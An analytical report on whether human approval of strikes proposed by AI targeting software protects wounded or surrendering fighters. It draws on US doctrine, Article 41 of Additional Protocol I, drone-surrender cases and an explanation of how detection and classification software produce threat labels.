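# Human approval of lethal strikes on automated threat labels, and the protection of fighters who are out of combat

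## How a strike is approved on an automated label

Armed forces use software to pick out people and objects that may be worth attacking, and in many cases a person then decides whether the strike goes ahead. The software's output, called a threat label, marks a person or object as hostile or as a proposed target, often with a score. The approver is the person whose consent a strike needs. US officials treat this consent as the main safeguard on AI in war. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by the CNN reporter Lyngaas, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling a Senate committee in 2026 that "humans make decisions". The narrower question of whether this safeguard works for enemy fighters who can no longer fight is harder to check.

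In a hypothetical engagement, a drone circles over a farm track and sends live video to a command post. Three soldiers in enemy uniform walk along the track with rifles, and software draws a box around each of them and marks each as a threat. One of them then drops beside a ditch and stops moving, but his label doesn't change. The approver, who sits at the command post and has never seen the place, must accept or reject the label without knowing whether the man is wounded, dead, or taking cover from the drone with his rifle ready.

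The law of war forbids attacking a fighter who is hors de combat ("out of combat"). Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, this means a fighter who is in enemy hands, clearly wants to surrender, or is disabled by wounds or sickness, as long as he neither fights nor tries to escape. If the man by the ditch is too badly wounded to fight, the rule protects him even if the software has correctly identified him as an enemy soldier.

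### The stages of an engagement

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an engagement into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers use this sequence for dynamic targeting, which covers targets that nobody had planned for when the day's orders went out. For planned strikes, staff begin three to four days ahead. The farm track is a dynamic case. This report calls the "fix" step identification and the "target" step approval, and it tr­eats "engage" as two events, the release of the weapon and its impact some time later.

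*Find.* Commanders first set priorities and choose which areas sensors will search. Software already does much of this work. In the Iran war of 2026, according to Lyngaas's sources, tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude went through satellite and signals data and flagged possible targets far faster than people could. This stage produces only candidates for a closer look.

In the *identify* step, sensors are directed at the candidate to confirm what it is and its exact location, and staff estimate how long it will stay within reach. A threat label belongs mainly to this step. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has demonstrated how the Maven Smart System, a targeting program from the company Palantir, identifies potential targets and moves them into a work queue for military leaders. Before that, he said, staff worked across eight or nine systems and moved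 detections between them by hand. That was slow, but presumably several people had looked at a detection before anyone asked for approval.

During the tracking stage, sensors continuously watch the target. If they lose it, staff may have to identify it again. With an unbroken track, the command post knows it is still watching the same man, but someone has to check separately whether he is now out of combat.

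In the approval stage, staff choose a weapon and an intended effect. They check the rules of engagement, the list of places that nobody may strike, the likely harm to bystanders and the law of war, then obtain the required consent. This can be the longest stage, but where an armed drone finds the target itself, Air Force doctrine allows approval and release to follow without lengthy coordination. The whole sequence may have to fit into minutes, so the doctrine recommends running steps side by side. The command post with the best information should have the authority to approve, and it may be well below the senior commander.

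*Release and impact.* Staff confirm once more that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. At least one more person may therefore look at the target before the weapon is fired, though under the doctrine the purpose of that look is to check for hostility. The weapon then takes time to arrive, and the condition of the man on the ground can change before it does.

*Assess.* Sensors look for the effect of the strike. With the most fleeting targets, this assessment has to be quick because it may lead to a recommendation to attack again. The people in view after a first strike include anyone it wounded, so a second run through the stages starts with a group likely to include fighters who are out of combat.

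Software has sped up some of these stages more than others. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran the US bombing campaign against Iran in 2025, has said that the pace of operations in Afghanistan once depended on how fast people could gather and analyse data. Data analytics and then AI eased that limit, and his former command now has a system that can handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas notes that more data also required more people to review and approve the results. Machines now do much of the finding and identifying, but one person still approves the proposals, either one at a time or in batches.

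### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop strikes only if a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop strikes unless a person stops it. If the person looks at the man by the ditch and cannot decide in time, the system will strike him only if she is on the loop.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to strike to people. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapon systems, defines them as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Department also recognises semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if its software finds possible targets, points them out to the operator and ranks those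 selected, as long as the operator decides which of them to engage.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 commentary in the online law journal Just Security, roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with supervised autonomous weapons, which an operator can override. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview, its chief executive described a procedure in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. Changing the settings or orders would be enough to move such a drone from one class to the other.

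Decision-support software often falls outside these categories. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to a program that only produces a ranked list, even when everyone on the list is then targeted in a strike. The position is similar internationally. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, says states should address AI-led targeting systems in addition to agreeing a treaty on autonomous weapons. It describes the pattern so far as more attacks with "scant human evaluation".

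Under the US definitions, an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The Department's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. It is unclear whether the three soldiers on the farm track would qualify, and Just Security also finds the limits of the term unclear. If they do, the operator can select all three at once, and the weapon counts as semi-autonomous even though nobody has assessed the man by the ditch separately. The law of war would still protect him, but the definition would not require anyone to check his condition.

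Phrases such as "human in the loop" also lack a secure place in official policy. Before the 2023 directive, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop" had never appeared in Department policy. A Pentagon official nevertheless told Lyngaas that, under the 2023 directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that specifies little about what an approver must be able to see.

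### What the approver has left to decide

An arrangement can satisfy the definition of human in the loop and still leave the approver almost nothing to judge. For example, two command posts might receive the same case from the farm track, and both need a person's consent to strike. In the first, the approver has live video, can ask the drone crew to circle lower, and can delay the decision while she watches the man by the ditch. In the second, the approver has a still image with three boxes, three scores and two buttons, and the next case is already waiting.

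The approver with the video can carry out an independent review, a check that uses evidence other than the label and could lead her to reject it. Her colleague with the still image can hardly do so. Before the case reaches him, software has selected where to look, whom to box and which frame to display, and a single frame cannot show that the man has stopped moving. He can still agree or object, but he has little basis for an objection.

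*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing that September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that the presence of a person creates a false sense of security. Kahn's main concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The approver with the still image has an additional problem, because the evidence against the label never reaches him.

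Kahn does not want humans to control everything directly, and she gives a good counterexample. When an F/A-18 fighter jet is catapulted off an aircraft carrier, the pilot is told not to touch the control stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than a person can and manual correction makes crashes more likely. The pilot deliberately stays out of the loop but remains responsible. The computer's instruments can measure what a safe launch depends on, whereas no instrument on a drone can measure whether a man beside a ditch is still able and willing to fight. How far the example applies to strikes therefore depends on how much of the relevant evidence the software has, and on whether the person approving the strike has more.

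### Identity and present condition

Discussions of "correct" targeting often merge a person's identity (whether he is a fighter) with his present condition (whether he is out of combat). The two need different evidence. Uniform, weapon, location and intercepted calls are evidence of identity, and analysts can gather them hours in advance because a soldier in the morning is normally still a soldier in the afternoon. His condition can change within a second, and only someone watching at that moment will see it. An approver who confirms that all three men on the track are enemy soldiers has checked their identity properly, but still doesn't know whether the one on the ground is out of combat.

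Under US Air Force doctrine, staff identify a prospective target at three levels: whether it is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what it intends. Intent is the closest of the three to present condition, but staff use it mainly to set priorities. They infer it from evidence such as movement relative to friendly forces, which a man lying still does not provide. None of the three levels records a wound or an attempt to surrender, so identity can easily take up the attention available. Those who review the strike under the law of war at the approval stage ought to notice either one, but they have to rely on the information collected at earlier stages.

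Most public debate concerns identity, above all the danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to explain in their doctrine how they will continue to protect civilians when they use AI in attacks. Verity Coyle, a deputy director at the organisation, asks for safeguards that guarantee attacks distinguish civilians from combatants in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. The discussion in Washington has the same focus, both in the bills that Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* examines and in the questions for defence officials that Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) propose in *Questions for Congress*.

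The emphasis on civilians is understandable. In February 2026 a US strike hit an elementary school in Iran and killed at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. Members of Congress asked whether AI was partly at fault, and when Lyngaas wrote in May, nobody outside the investigation could tell. But measures that protect civilians may do little for fighters who are out of combat. For example, an up-to-date register of schools and hospitals would protect the people inside them, but not a wounded fighter who has been correctly identified as a fighter.

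Researchers could measure whether approvers can judge a fighter's present condition. They could show approvers recordings of engagements in which every fighter's condition is known, attach the same threat label to every fighter, and count how often approvers reject it. The recordings would need to include both fighters who are out of combat and fighters who are still active. Otherwise an approver could score perfectly without judging anyone's condition, either by accepting every label or by rejecting every label, which would be no use to a commander. There is little direct evidence of this kind, and much of the related evidence comes from people who were judging something other than wounds or surrender. The questions for all of this evidence are how much more often approvers reject the label on a fighter who is out of combat than on one who is still fighting, and whether that difference shrinks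 when labels arrive faster than people can check them.

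## What an observer must establish to judge that a fighter is out of combat

Article 41 forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker has recognised as out of combat or who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. An attacker therefore can't excuse a strike by saying that he overlooked an obvious surrender. A fighter is protected if he is captured, surrenders or is incapacitated, but in each case he loses that protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

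The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls this rule fundamental and has recorded it as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Its version, Rule 47, applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The text of Rule 47, as quoted in Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018), differs slightly from Article 41. It adds shipwreck to the causes of incapacity, and it protects people "who are recognized as hors de combat" without mentioning those who should be recognized as such. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, but the Air Force lawyer Adam Reitz reports in Articles of War's *Hors De Combat* (2024) that a review by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted Article 41 as a restatement of the law.

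### The facts behind each ground

Buchan notes that a fighter can be so completely in the enemy's power that he no longer poses a military threat, even before anyone seizes him. Jean de Preux takes a similar view in the Red Cross commentary on Article 41, excerpted by the Case Matrix Network. He counts an unarmed soldier whom the enemy surprises in his sleep as out of combat, and he treats an airman parachuting from an aircraft in distress as temporarily out of combat. The observer therefore has to find out who controls the fighter and whether he can still resist. If friendly troops are already guarding him, a radio message from them will settle this better than a picture.

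Surrender depends on what the fighter communicates. De Preux writes that surrender on land has no strict formalities, but a soldier usually lays down his weapon and raises his hands. He may also stop firing, wave a white flag and come out of shelter with his hands up. A soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon, such as a rifle on his shoulder. In a paper for the Geneva security centre DCAF, Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute divide surrender into an attempt, a period of processing and completion. In their account, a fighter falls into the enemy's power after the enemy has concluded that his surrender is sincere and unconditional. The ban on attacking him covers the interval before that, even if his captors have not yet reached him.

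To count as incapacitated, a fighter must be wounded or sick, and this must leave him unable to defend himself. An observer can easily see one of these conditions and miss the other. De Preux says explicitly that a wound or a partial handicap isn't enough, and the law doesn't require anyone to spare a badly wounded man who is firing or preparing to fire. But an unconscious man doesn't have to signal anything to be protected.

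The condition about hostile acts applies to what the fighter does next. In the legal literature, such acts include resuming the fight, communicating with his own side and destroying equipment. An observer can see some of these, but may be unable to tell a man speaking quietly into a radio from a man holding his jaw.

| What the observer must establish | Signs for someone with a direct view | What aerial or thermal video may show |
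|---|---|---|
| Friendly forces control him | Guards stand over him, his hands are tied, he goes where they direct him | Several figures close together, often without a clear sign of who is guarding whom |
| He intends to surrender | He puts down his weapon, raises his hands, shows a white flag or leaves cover with his hands up | Raised arms, which look short from directly overhead; a cloth whose colour a thermal camera can't record |
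| Wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself | Lost limbs, a severe chest or head wound, hands busy with the wound, a weapon dropped because of it | Posture and movement, but often no visible wound; a cold rifle may blend into the ground |
| He is neither fighting nor escaping | Both hands in view, no weapon in them, no spotting or directing of others | Reaching, crawling or gesturing, if the video runs long enough; no radio traffic |

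Most of the signs in the middle column come from de Preux and from Reitz, who wrote with direct sight in mind. The right-hand column is an inference from how the cameras work and would need to be tested with real footage. A thermal camera records differences in heat, which makes a body easy to find at night but removes colour and much surface detail. An observer can also tell little about consciousness from heat, because the body of a man who has just died is still warm.

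### Stillness, crawling and a dropped weapon

The man by the ditch is lying still, but an unhurt soldier might do the same under a drone. Reitz suggests asking whether a wound is visible and whether the observer saw the enemy being attacked. On the farm track, the observer saw no wound and no attack, only the man dropping. That counts against incapacity, though not decisively, because he could have collapsed from sickness or from a wound received before the drone arrived.

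Reitz treats hidden hands as a reason to think that a fighter is still dangerous, for example when he lies with his back to the observer. This sign also works badly from the air, because a drone overhead sees the back of anyone lying face down. If the fighter has fallen on his arms, the camera angle alone will make him look more suspicious than he would to a soldier standing beside him.

Crawling is even harder to interpret, because the man may be heading for a medic, for cover or for his rifle, and the first few metres can look the same. He may also be trying to get away from the enemy, and sources differ on whether that would end his protection. Article 41 applies the condition that a person not attempt to escape to all three grounds for being out of combat. The Case Matrix Network applies it only to people who are in enemy hands or have expressed an intention to surrender. On that narrower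 reading, a wounded man who drags himself towards cover does not lose his protection by moving.

A weapon on the ground is good evidence that a wounded man is out of combat if the observer saw him drop it and can now see his hands. The evidence is much weaker if the observer didn't see him drop it, because he might have put the rifle down to use a radio or help someone else, and it may be within reach. According to Reitz, a wounded man becomes a target if he reaches for a weapon, but not merely because he could reach one.

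Deception makes it harder to judge whether a fighter is surrendering. Pretending to surrender in order to kill or capture an enemy is perfidy, which is unlawful, and an observer who has heard of one case will probably be more suspicious of the next fighter who raises their hands. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers who went forward to accept the surrender were killed. The facts are in dispute. A US military law handbook, which Buchan quotes, says that one group may have wanted to surrender while another fired without having seen the flag. If so, nobody feigned surrender, and the British mistakenly took one group's flag as a surrender by both.

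A fighter who feigns a wound may kill soldiers who approach him, but a drone crew can keep watching him at little risk to themselves. The crew therefore has more reason to wait before striking, unless he threatens troops nearby.

### When every fact is known and people still disagree

Better video would not remove all the difficulty. Reitz teaches at the US Army's school for military lawyers, where he and his colleagues ask students whether the soldier in a short case is out of combat. In the case, a bullet hits an advancing infantryman in the thigh. He drops his weapon, reaches into a first-aid kit to dress the wound, screams for a medic and shouts that he is going to die.

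Reitz reports that the vocal majority of the class always says the wounded soldier is not out of combat, usually because the gun is close and he could reach for it. When the instructors make him an American and change nothing else, most of the class says he is out of combat, pointing out that he is wounded, has no weapon and is busy with his leg.

This was a classroom exercise, not a controlled experiment. Reitz gives no head counts, and the most vocal students may not have spoken for the majority. But the exercise dealt directly with out-of-combat status, and the students had facts that an approver would rarely get from a drone, including what the man was shouting. They still changed their answer when his nationality changed. An approver nearly always judges enemies, so if the pattern holds outside the classroom, her errors would tend to go in one direction.

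Reitz partly blames the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which says that a wounded person must be "wholly disabled from fighting" to receive protection. Read literally, that could exclude a man with a bullet wound who can still throw a punch. Reitz would replace the phrase with Article 41's test of whether wounds have left the man incapable of defending himself. He would also have soldiers presume that a clearly wounded enemy is out of combat. Under his test, the infantryman is protected until he reaches for the gun. The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, since it was the same for both nationalities. A vague test presumably makes it easier for the students' sympathies to influence their judgments.

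The *Manual* also says that people who seek protection as wounded should make their condition clear if possible. The words "if possible" matter for the man by the ditch because he may be unconscious and unable to signal. An approver who waits for a signal from him is applying the test for surrender to a man who may be incapacitated. In a 2019 policy note about autonomous weapons, Article 36 raised a related worry that people in areas where such weapons operate may end up having to show that they are not targets. The group also doubts that software can capture a status that depends so heavily on context.

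### Buchan's test on the farm track

For surrender, Buchan proposes three questions. Has the person performed a positive act that clearly shows they no longer intend to take part in the fighting? Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the opposing force to notice the act? Has the person submitted unconditionally to that force's authority? Buchan derives the test from military manuals and other state practice on land, and admits that there is little state practice to draw on.

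The man by the ditch has not surrendered, because falling down and lying still are not a positive act. He may still be out of combat through incapacity, which the approver has to assess separately.

Suppose instead that one of his companions notices the drone, puts his rifle on the track and raises both hands. Many military manuals accept this as surrender, so he passes the first question. He would have failed it if he had turned and run. During the 1991 Gulf War, US forces kept attacking Iraqi troops who were retreating near the Kuwaiti border. The Pentagon defended this by arguing that a retreating force can turn and fight again. The ICRC also accepts that the law allows attacks on retreating troops.

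Buchan concludes that a white flag has no settled meaning as a surrender signal. Manuals from Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender. The United States says that it technically signals only a wish to negotiate, and Canada and Côte d'Ivoire say that it doesn't necessarily mean surrender. The British manual also defines it as a wish to negotiate, but adds that in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it during an action. An approver who sees a lone soldier waving something white therefore has good reason to look longer, whichever meaning her own manual gives it.

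Buchan contrasts a soldier fighting at speed in the dark, who may reasonably miss an offer of surrender, with a commander who has the enemy pinned down. The commander may have to check with binoculars or night-vision goggles, if doing so doesn't compromise the military objective. An approver watching live video is closer to the commander. She can ask the drone crew to circle lower, and if no one is in danger she loses little by looking again. A colleague who has only a still image may miss a man's raised hands because the software chose a frame from before he raised them. It is unclear under the test whether to judge the colleague by what he saw or by what his command post could have shown him.

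In the 1991 Gulf War, US tanks fitted with plough blades broke through Iraqi defences and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who had sought to surrender. The Pentagon's report said that an offer of surrender must come when the other side can receive it and act on it. It also said that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes the risk that his opponent will not see him give up or can't stop in time. That reasoning has some force for tanks in the middle of an assault, but much less for a drone that has been circling over three men for ten minutes.

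The third question, whether the fighter has submitted, takes time to answer. A surrendering fighter has to follow reasonable orders, such as to kneel, lie down or keep still, and Buchan reads state practice as treating refusal as a hostile act. During the Falklands war, the head of the British Army's legal services said that troops still under fire could stay where they were and tell surrendering soldiers to come forward, if this didn't expose them to crossfire. If the drone has no loudspeaker, the approver can't give the man on the track any orders. She can see whether he keeps his hands up and stays away from the rifle, but she shouldn't treat his failure to kneel or lie down as defiance when nobody has told him to.

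His surrender doesn't protect his two companions. If one of them is still armed and able to fight, he remains a lawful target. The law forbids aiming at the surrendering man, but it doesn't rule out all harm to him from an attack on his companion. That harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To make that comparison, the approver has to know that one of the three figures in her picture has surrendered.

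### Whether being outmatched is enough

Some philosophers argue that more people are out of combat than armies usually assume, because whether a fighter is defenceless depends on what his attacker can do. They imagine a tank brigade alone in the desert that meets a platoon of enemy infantry. The crews can see rifles, but no radio and no weapon that could damage a tank. The infantrymen are healthy and have not offered to surrender, but nothing they do can affect the tanks. On this argument, they are therefore out of combat and the crews may not kill them. The crews could instead drive on, disarm them or take them prisoner.

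If infantry accompanies the tanks, the philosophers conclude that the platoon is not out of combat. It is at least as badly outmatched as it was against the tanks alone, but its rifles can now kill someone. The test is therefore whether the fighters can do harm, regardless of their own chance of surviving.

Three soldiers with rifles may have little chance of hitting a drone high above the farm track. If they also had no way to harm or report on anyone else, then under the argument all three would be protected, including the two still standing. To apply the argument, the approver would need to know where her own side's troops are and what the three men can communicate, and a picture of the men shows neither. The philosophers accept that the claim fails if there is any uncertainty about this, and in practice there nearly always would be.

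The legal objection is that Article 41 requires surrender, or incapacity caused by wounds or sickness, and not just military inferiority. The infantrymen are neither wounded nor sick. Buchan adds that an attacker generally has no duty to first offer the enemy a chance to surrender, even if that enemy is hopelessly outgunned. People who have parachuted from an aircraft in distress are an exception. Some human rights bodies and scholars would also require a state to attempt capture where it controls the situation in a civil war, but the law on this is unsettled.

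The phrase about being in the enemy's power gives the philosophers' view some support in the text. If a fighter can be in the enemy's power without being seized, perhaps overwhelming force can put him there. But states treat retreating troops as targets because they may recover and fight elsewhere, and the same is true of a platoon that can't hurt a tank today. The philosophers also concede that it is lawful to attack a supply train far from the front, although the soldiers aboard may be defenceless, and say they have no direct answer to that objection. The narrower reading is the stronger account of the present law, so an approver can't treat the two men on the track as out of combat just because they can't shoot down the drone.

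### Surrender to aircraft and drones

In Iraq in 2007, the crew of a US Apache helicopter attacked a truck carrying two insurgents, then radioed headquarters that the men had come out wanting to surrender. Headquarters relayed a military lawyer's advice that the men "cannot surrender to aircraft" and were still valid targets. The crew opened fire and eventually killed both. The exchange became public in 2010 through military logs that WikiLeaks published.

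Buchan agrees with the Oxford scholar Adam Roberts, who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". Roberts said that soldiers on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they do so clearly and unequivocally. The rule requires a helicopter crew not to attack them, even if it has no means of taking prisoners. The crew had already read the men's behaviour as surrender, so better sensors or more time to look would not have saved them. The person whose job was to know the rule made the error during human review.

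No special rule has replaced this for drones. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) notes that existing treaties and custom don't explicitly regulate the distinctive features of unmanned systems, and offers military units a checklist for using them lawfully. Ukraine has invited Russian soldiers to surrender to drones through a project called "I Want to Live", which Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) discusses. The invitation helps the drone's pilot as well as the soldier, because it gives the pilot some reason to expect a surrender before seeing any sign of one.

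There are now several reports of people surrendering to remotely operated machines. In *'Robots don't bleed'*, Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026) report that in an operation in the summer of 2025, two Russians raised their hands and followed orders from Ukrainian ground robots and drones, whose pilot was miles away. The Ukrainian commander says no one fired a shot. He also says it was the first capture of its kind, a claim the reporters found hard to corroborate.

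*Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) describes a video that the robot's manufacturer released. Three soldiers come out of a shelter with their hands raised, approach a ground robot armed with a machine gun, take off their equipment and lie down. One of them is injured and bleeding. Nobody has independently verified the footage, but it is a good example of what an observer would hope to see, since each step gives the operator another chance to check the one before. The injured soldier could still walk, so his wound may not have incapacitated him, but his raised hands were enough to put him out of combat.

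24 Канал's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the clearest account of how long a surrender to a drone can take. It describes a two-day operation near Pokrovsk in which a drone with a loudspeaker told Russian soldiers to lay down their weapons, and three of them followed it to Ukrainian positions. РИА Новости's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reports that a Russian drone led a Ukrainian soldier to Russian lines. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim that it took more than 250 prisoners in an operation that used remote-controlled ground robots.

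These accounts come largely from armies, a state news agency and a manufacturer, all of which gain from publishing successes. They can't be used to estimate how often drone crews missed or ignored a surrender, because the people who could report it are mostly dead. They do show that soldiers can surrender to a remotely controlled machine. In the better-described cases, the soldiers could receive an order or follow a moving drone, and the operator could watch them comply, which seems to have helped. The two days near Pokrovsk cover the whole operation, not just the time needed to recognise the surrender, but the encounter was still very different from an approver looking once at a picture and pressing a button.

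### What one look can settle

A single clear image can be enough for the approver to withhold a strike. If it shows a man in the open with both hands raised, he has given the usual sign of surrender, and she doesn't have to predict whether he will stick to it. An image is also enough if it shows a man so badly wounded that he plainly can't defend himself. It can also show that a wounded man is still in combat, for instance if he has a bandaged leg but is aiming a rifle at someone.

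An approver can't tell from a single moment whether a man lying down with no visible wound is out of combat. The approver needs to see what happens before and after: how he fell, where his rifle went, whether he moves with a purpose and what his companions do. If they drag him to cover and start bandaging him, that is better evidence than his posture. The sources set no minimum observation time, and a fixed one would make little sense. Two seconds may be enough for a man who raises his hands, but a disciplined soldier can lie as still as an unconscious one for as long as the drone can stay.

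If watching a fighter doesn't show whether he is out of combat, the approver needs other evidence, from a lower pass, another camera angle or troops on the ground. Using a loudspeaker to call on him to surrender would also help if he can hear it. If he raises his hands, the approver knows he is surrendering, but if he doesn't respond, he may be refusing or unconscious.

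## What an automated threat label says and leaves out

An approver sees a threat label only after a series of software steps, each of which discards part of what the sensors recorded. Armies publish little about the steps they use, but battlefield medicine has a similar system. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a British research system that uses drone video to help medics judge from a distance which soldiers are hurt. The system looks for casualties instead of targets, but most of the steps are the same.

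### From video to a box on the screen

The drone's video of the farm track goes to a detector, a program that searches each frame for people and draws a box around each one. The ATRACT team began with YOLO-v12, which had been trained mostly on ground-level pictures. It did worse on pictures taken from above, especially when people overlapped, so the team retrained it on aerial pictures of soldiers.

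The software then tracks each person by linking his boxes from one frame to the next. When soldiers in the ATRACT footage overlapped, swapped places or left the picture and came back, their identity numbers sometimes changed, and the team had to rematch the boxes by position and path. If a companion on the farm track bends over the man by the ditch and their numbers swap, the software will attribute the companion's movements to the man on the ground.

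To classify a person, the software crops the video to him, turns the clip into a list of numbers that summarise his posture and movement, and compares them with patterns learned from examples. It can choose only among the classes its developers gave it. ATRACT has six: arm injury, head injury, limping, walking and collapsing, crawling, and running. A threat classifier might have "armed person", "unarmed person" and "vehicle". The software gives each class a score. In many classifiers the scores must add up to 1, so a person who fits none of the classes can still get a high score for the nearest one.

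Someone also has to set a threshold, say 0.8, above which the screen shows a threat label. Article 36 uses the term "target profile" for the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. Its simplest example is a landmine. An anti-personnel mine may react to any weight above 10 kg, which includes farmers and many animals as well as soldiers. A narrower profile matches fewer unintended targets but misses more real ones. Article 36 was writing about weapons that fire without anyone evaluating the sensor data, but whoever sets the threshold for an approver's screen faces the same trade-off.

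Tightening the profile won't necessarily protect the man by the ditch. He matches it because he is an enemy soldier with a rifle, which is what the developers wanted it to find. If he is wounded, that changes whether he is a lawful target, but it doesn't change any of the features the profile uses.

The last step is the display. ATRACT's interface shows the video and the soldier's heart rate next to the software's conclusion, so a medic can compare them. The approver gets only a still image with a box and a score. Ahmad and colleagues point out that limping, crawling and collapsing can look similar in a single frame but differ clearly over time, so the still image leaves out the movement that would have helped the approver most.

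### Labels drawn from records

Software can also label a person without camera images, by comparing records of their contacts and movements with those of known fighters, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did in Gaza. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) lists field intelligence, open sources and social networks among the material for databases used by systems that recognise people by face, posture or behaviour.

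Suppose the software labels one of the three soldiers because his phone has been in regular contact with an artillery unit for a month. That may be better evidence of his identity than anything the drone can see. But he would get the same label whether he was walking, holding up his hands or bleeding in the ditch, because the calculation doesn't include his present condition. A label based on live video at least uses images of his body as it is now, and developers could train the software to respond to a fall. If the label is based on records, someone has to look at him separately to see whether he is out of combat.

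The two kinds can be hard to tell apart on a screen. If the program places a label from last month's phone records over a box in live video, the approver may think the software has assessed the man in the picture, when it has only located him.

### Why the label stays the same when a man falls

The simplest reason is that the software may have no category for a fighter who is out of combat. Even ATRACT, which is built to find injured soldiers, has no class for surrender or for lying still. It counts crawling as uninjured, although a badly wounded soldier may crawl. It also has no class for diving to the ground, so it might well classify an unhurt soldier taking cover as walking and collapsing. A developer who added that class to a threat system without adding one for taking cover would replace the error of missing wounded soldiers with that of counting unhurt ones as wounded.

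This gap matters less when the target is an object. According to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. A missile can't surrender or lose consciousness, so software that recognises missiles doesn't need categories for these conditions, whereas software that recognises soldiers does.

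Adding the category would require examples, which are scarce. The ATRACT team filmed healthy cadets acting out injuries, because collecting data from wounded soldiers is difficult and ethically fraught. To make the cadets' heart and breathing rates more realistic, the team adjusted them using the records of intensive care patients. It matched an arm injury to bleeding, a collapse to cardiac arrest and a head injury to brain injury. This is a reasonable start, but a cadet told to collapse may not fall the way someone who has been shot does.

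Armies have much more footage of real fighters, but someone would still have to establish which of them were out of combat. A drone crew often can't tell, and after a strike there may be nobody left to examine. Conn and colleagues add that detailed datasets take more time and money to produce, and that overly coarse data makes testing worse. Testers can't use a dataset that labels everyone in uniform "enemy soldier" to check whether a system distinguishes the wounded from the rest.

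The label may also be out of date. For example, the software might score the man at noon from the previous four seconds of video, in which he is walking with his rifle. If he drops three seconds later and the program doesn't score him again, the approver who opens the case at two minutes past noon will see a label for a walking man. Running the classifier every second would solve this problem, but if it has no class that fits his new condition, the new label would probably be the same.

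A score of 0.92 for "armed person" means that a man closely resembles the armed people in the training examples. Developers have to check separately whether labels with that score are right 92% of the time. Even if they are, the approver knows only that the man is very likely armed, and still needs to know whether he can defend himself or is trying to surrender.

### How little a label can change the odds

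An accurate system can be nearly useless for judging whether a fighter is out of combat, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a force observes 10,000 enemy fighters, of whom 500 (5%) are out of combat and 9,500 are active. The system labels 95% of the active fighters and 90% of those out of combat as threats. The second rate is lower, perhaps because some of the wounded have lost their weapons.

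It therefore labels 9,475 people, of whom 9,025 are active fighters and 450, or about 4.7%, are out of combat. Before seeing the label, an approver who knew the base rate would have put the chance that a given fighter was out of combat at 5%. The label lowers that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of fighters out of combat whom the system labels, and *a* the share of active fighters whom it labels, then:

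share out of combat among those labelled = (*b* × *h*) ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *a*)

The label affects the estimated share of fighters who are out of combat through the ratio of *h* to *a*. When the two are equal, they cancel out and the share among labelled fighters equals the base rate. Here the ratio is 0.90 to 0.95, so the label changes the share very little. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of labels, but the share would stay about the same unless the higher threshold removed proportionally more of the fighters who are out of combat.

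| Out of combat before any label | Active fighters labelled | Fighters out of combat labelled | Out of combat among those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 95% | 90% | 38.7% |
| 40% | 95% | 10% | 6.6% |

All the figures in the table are invented. The rows with a 40% base rate represent the minutes after a first strike, when many of the people in view may be wounded. At that rate, the system that looked harmless at 5% produces a list on which more than a third of the people are out of combat, though the scores on the screen may look the same.

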